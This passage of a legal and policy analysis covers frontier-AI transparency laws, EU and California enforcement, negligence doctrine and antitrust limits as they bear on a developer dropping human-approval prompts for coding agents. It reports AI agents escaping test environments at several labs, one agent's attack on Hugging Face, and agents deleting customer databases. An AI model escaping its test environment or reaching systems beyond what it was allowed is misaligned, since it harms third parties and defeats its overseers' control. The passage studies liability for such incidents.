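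New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must comply with their published frameworks and, after material changes, republish them with a justification. The amended text published by the New York State Senate has the same exclusion for information available outside foundation models. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

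The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its requirements may become more detailed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator can write rules under the Act. The firm also warns that both states' laws could conflict with a presidential order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

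An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with enough access could find out whether a developer still uses a safeguard its framework describes, which readers of the framework cannot. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the audits will be much less useful for judging whether removing a safeguard was wise.

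### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The highest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

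The first major case may concern the agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies replied on 24 November and that the Commission wants to know how they have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

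The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. No court has yet decided whether the official is right.

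Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, told a meeting of experts in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had all lost control of agents. The European Commission still asked two of the companies to account for their own safeguards.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the company's "flawed and exploitable testing environment".

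IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The second is that unsafe testing was a public nuisance because its potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed its social value. Neither claim depends on OpenAI having been less careful than its competitors. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

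California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe up to $400,000 in total, though a court could count differently. A court order would probably matter more to OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender any resulting profits. No court has ruled on the allegations.

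OpenAI's public reply comes close to an industry-practice argument. A spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or even that they matched other companies'. It could also help the state, because if every major lab had identified the danger before July, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

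### Common practice in negligence law

A negligence claim raises the question of reasonable care more directly, because the plaintiff normally has to show that the company failed to take such care and that this failure caused the harm. Florida's suit against OpenAI, over harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT, includes a negligence claim, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

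American courts have long treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), a brakeman was on top of an icy freight car when the train jerked and threw him off. The railway asked the judge to tell the jury that handling the cars in the usual way was not negligent. The judge refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

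In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a missing safeguard. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Most owners of coastal tugs did not supply radios, but the court held these owners liable anyway because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

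In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand later reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would cost less than the harm it prevents, multiplied by the probability of that harm. On the cost figures used for the British test, approval is worth its cost in sessions with database access but costs far more than the harm it prevents in other sessions. Dropping it would therefore look negligent in the first case and reasonable in the second, whatever the four rivals did. Courts rarely have such exact figures, which is one reason they consider evidence of what others do.

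A customer who loses a database because of an AI agent may have to sue the developer under their contract rather than for negligence, because many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The contract may also limit what the developer owes. A stranger whose systems the agent breaks into has not agreed to any such limit.

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) apply these rules to AI. They warn that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they don't follow industry-leading safety practices. On this view, the developer should compare itself with the most careful companies, not with the four that dropped approval.

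CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. If it does, an American claimant might cite the Code as evidence of what careful developers do, although it would not bind an American court.

### Reasons to give custom more weight

American courts have traditionally judged doctors mainly by what other competent doctors do. Bryan Choi argued in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that software developers should receive similar treatment. All complex software contains errors, so a bad result is weak evidence of bad work, and a jury may be unable to tell a careless design from a reasonable one that failed. This concern applies strongly to AI models, because their developers often can't explain a model's behavior.

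But doctors have shared training, licensing and a large body of published trials, and AI developers have much less of each. Medical custom can still be wrong, as the history of tonsillectomy shows. Four companies that dropped a safeguard within a few months, perhaps by copying one another, have not yet established a professional standard.

In *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993), Judge Richard Posner reasoned that customers who might suffer the harm will pay for the safety they want, so an industry's custom may reflect a sensible balance between cost and risk. For example, a business that chooses a coding agent without approval prompts may be accepting a risk to its own files to work faster. But strangers have no such influence, and Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in that test, had no chance to accept or refuse the risk. The argument is also weaker when customers can't find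 out how often each agent causes damage, and they usually can't.

### When a developer has dropped a safeguard it once used

A claimant has an easier case against a developer that once used the missing safeguard. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, points out that negligence claims usually require someone to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. This may be hard when nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably safe, so Weil favours holding developers liable for some harms even if they were careful. If the developer has dropped a safeguard, the claimant can name it, and the developer's own experience shows that it was feasible and what it cost.

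American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to a safety improvement that a company made after the accident, because allowing this might discourage companies from making such improvements. The rule doesn't bar evidence that the company removed a safeguard before the accident.

People may also have relied on the safeguard. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had voluntarily posted a watchman at a road crossing. Stewart, a passenger in a truck, knew about the watchman, who gave no warning before a train hit the truck. The appeals court held that the railway owed a duty of care to travellers who knew of the practice and relied on it, even if no law required a watchman.

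By the same reasoning, the developer should tell its customers before it removes the prompts. Some customers may have chosen not to make regular backups because a person approved every deletion. With notice, they can make backups or turn approval back on. Notice doesn't help outsiders whose systems the agent can reach, which is another reason to keep approval for the riskiest commands.

A developer can still drop a safeguard, and a safety case that addresses the original reason for it can be the developer's best defence. A record that only lists competitors would help the claimant, because it suggests that nobody studied the developer's own product.

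### What rivals may tell one another

Better information about rivals would help with much of this work, but companies have to be careful how they obtain it. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, and courts usually look at the purpose and likely effects of the exchange. Sharing a newly discovered way to trick coding agents, or the results of a safety test, is much easier to defend than sharing prices or release dates. The EU's Code encourages signatories to share safety information, within the limits of EU law.

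It is riskier for companies to agree with each other on what to do, even for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, because the law doesn't let companies restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. Courts have been more tolerant of technical standards that companies develop through a fair process.

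An agreement among companies to do less for safety could also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers that jointly decided to drop a safeguard could face a similar accusation.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the U.S. government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce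 consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies that make the same choice have not necessarily made an agreement. The developer can read its rivals' published policies, publish its own test results and warn other companies about a dangerous fault. It should then decide by itself whether to keep the approval prompts, and keep a record showing that it made the decision independently.
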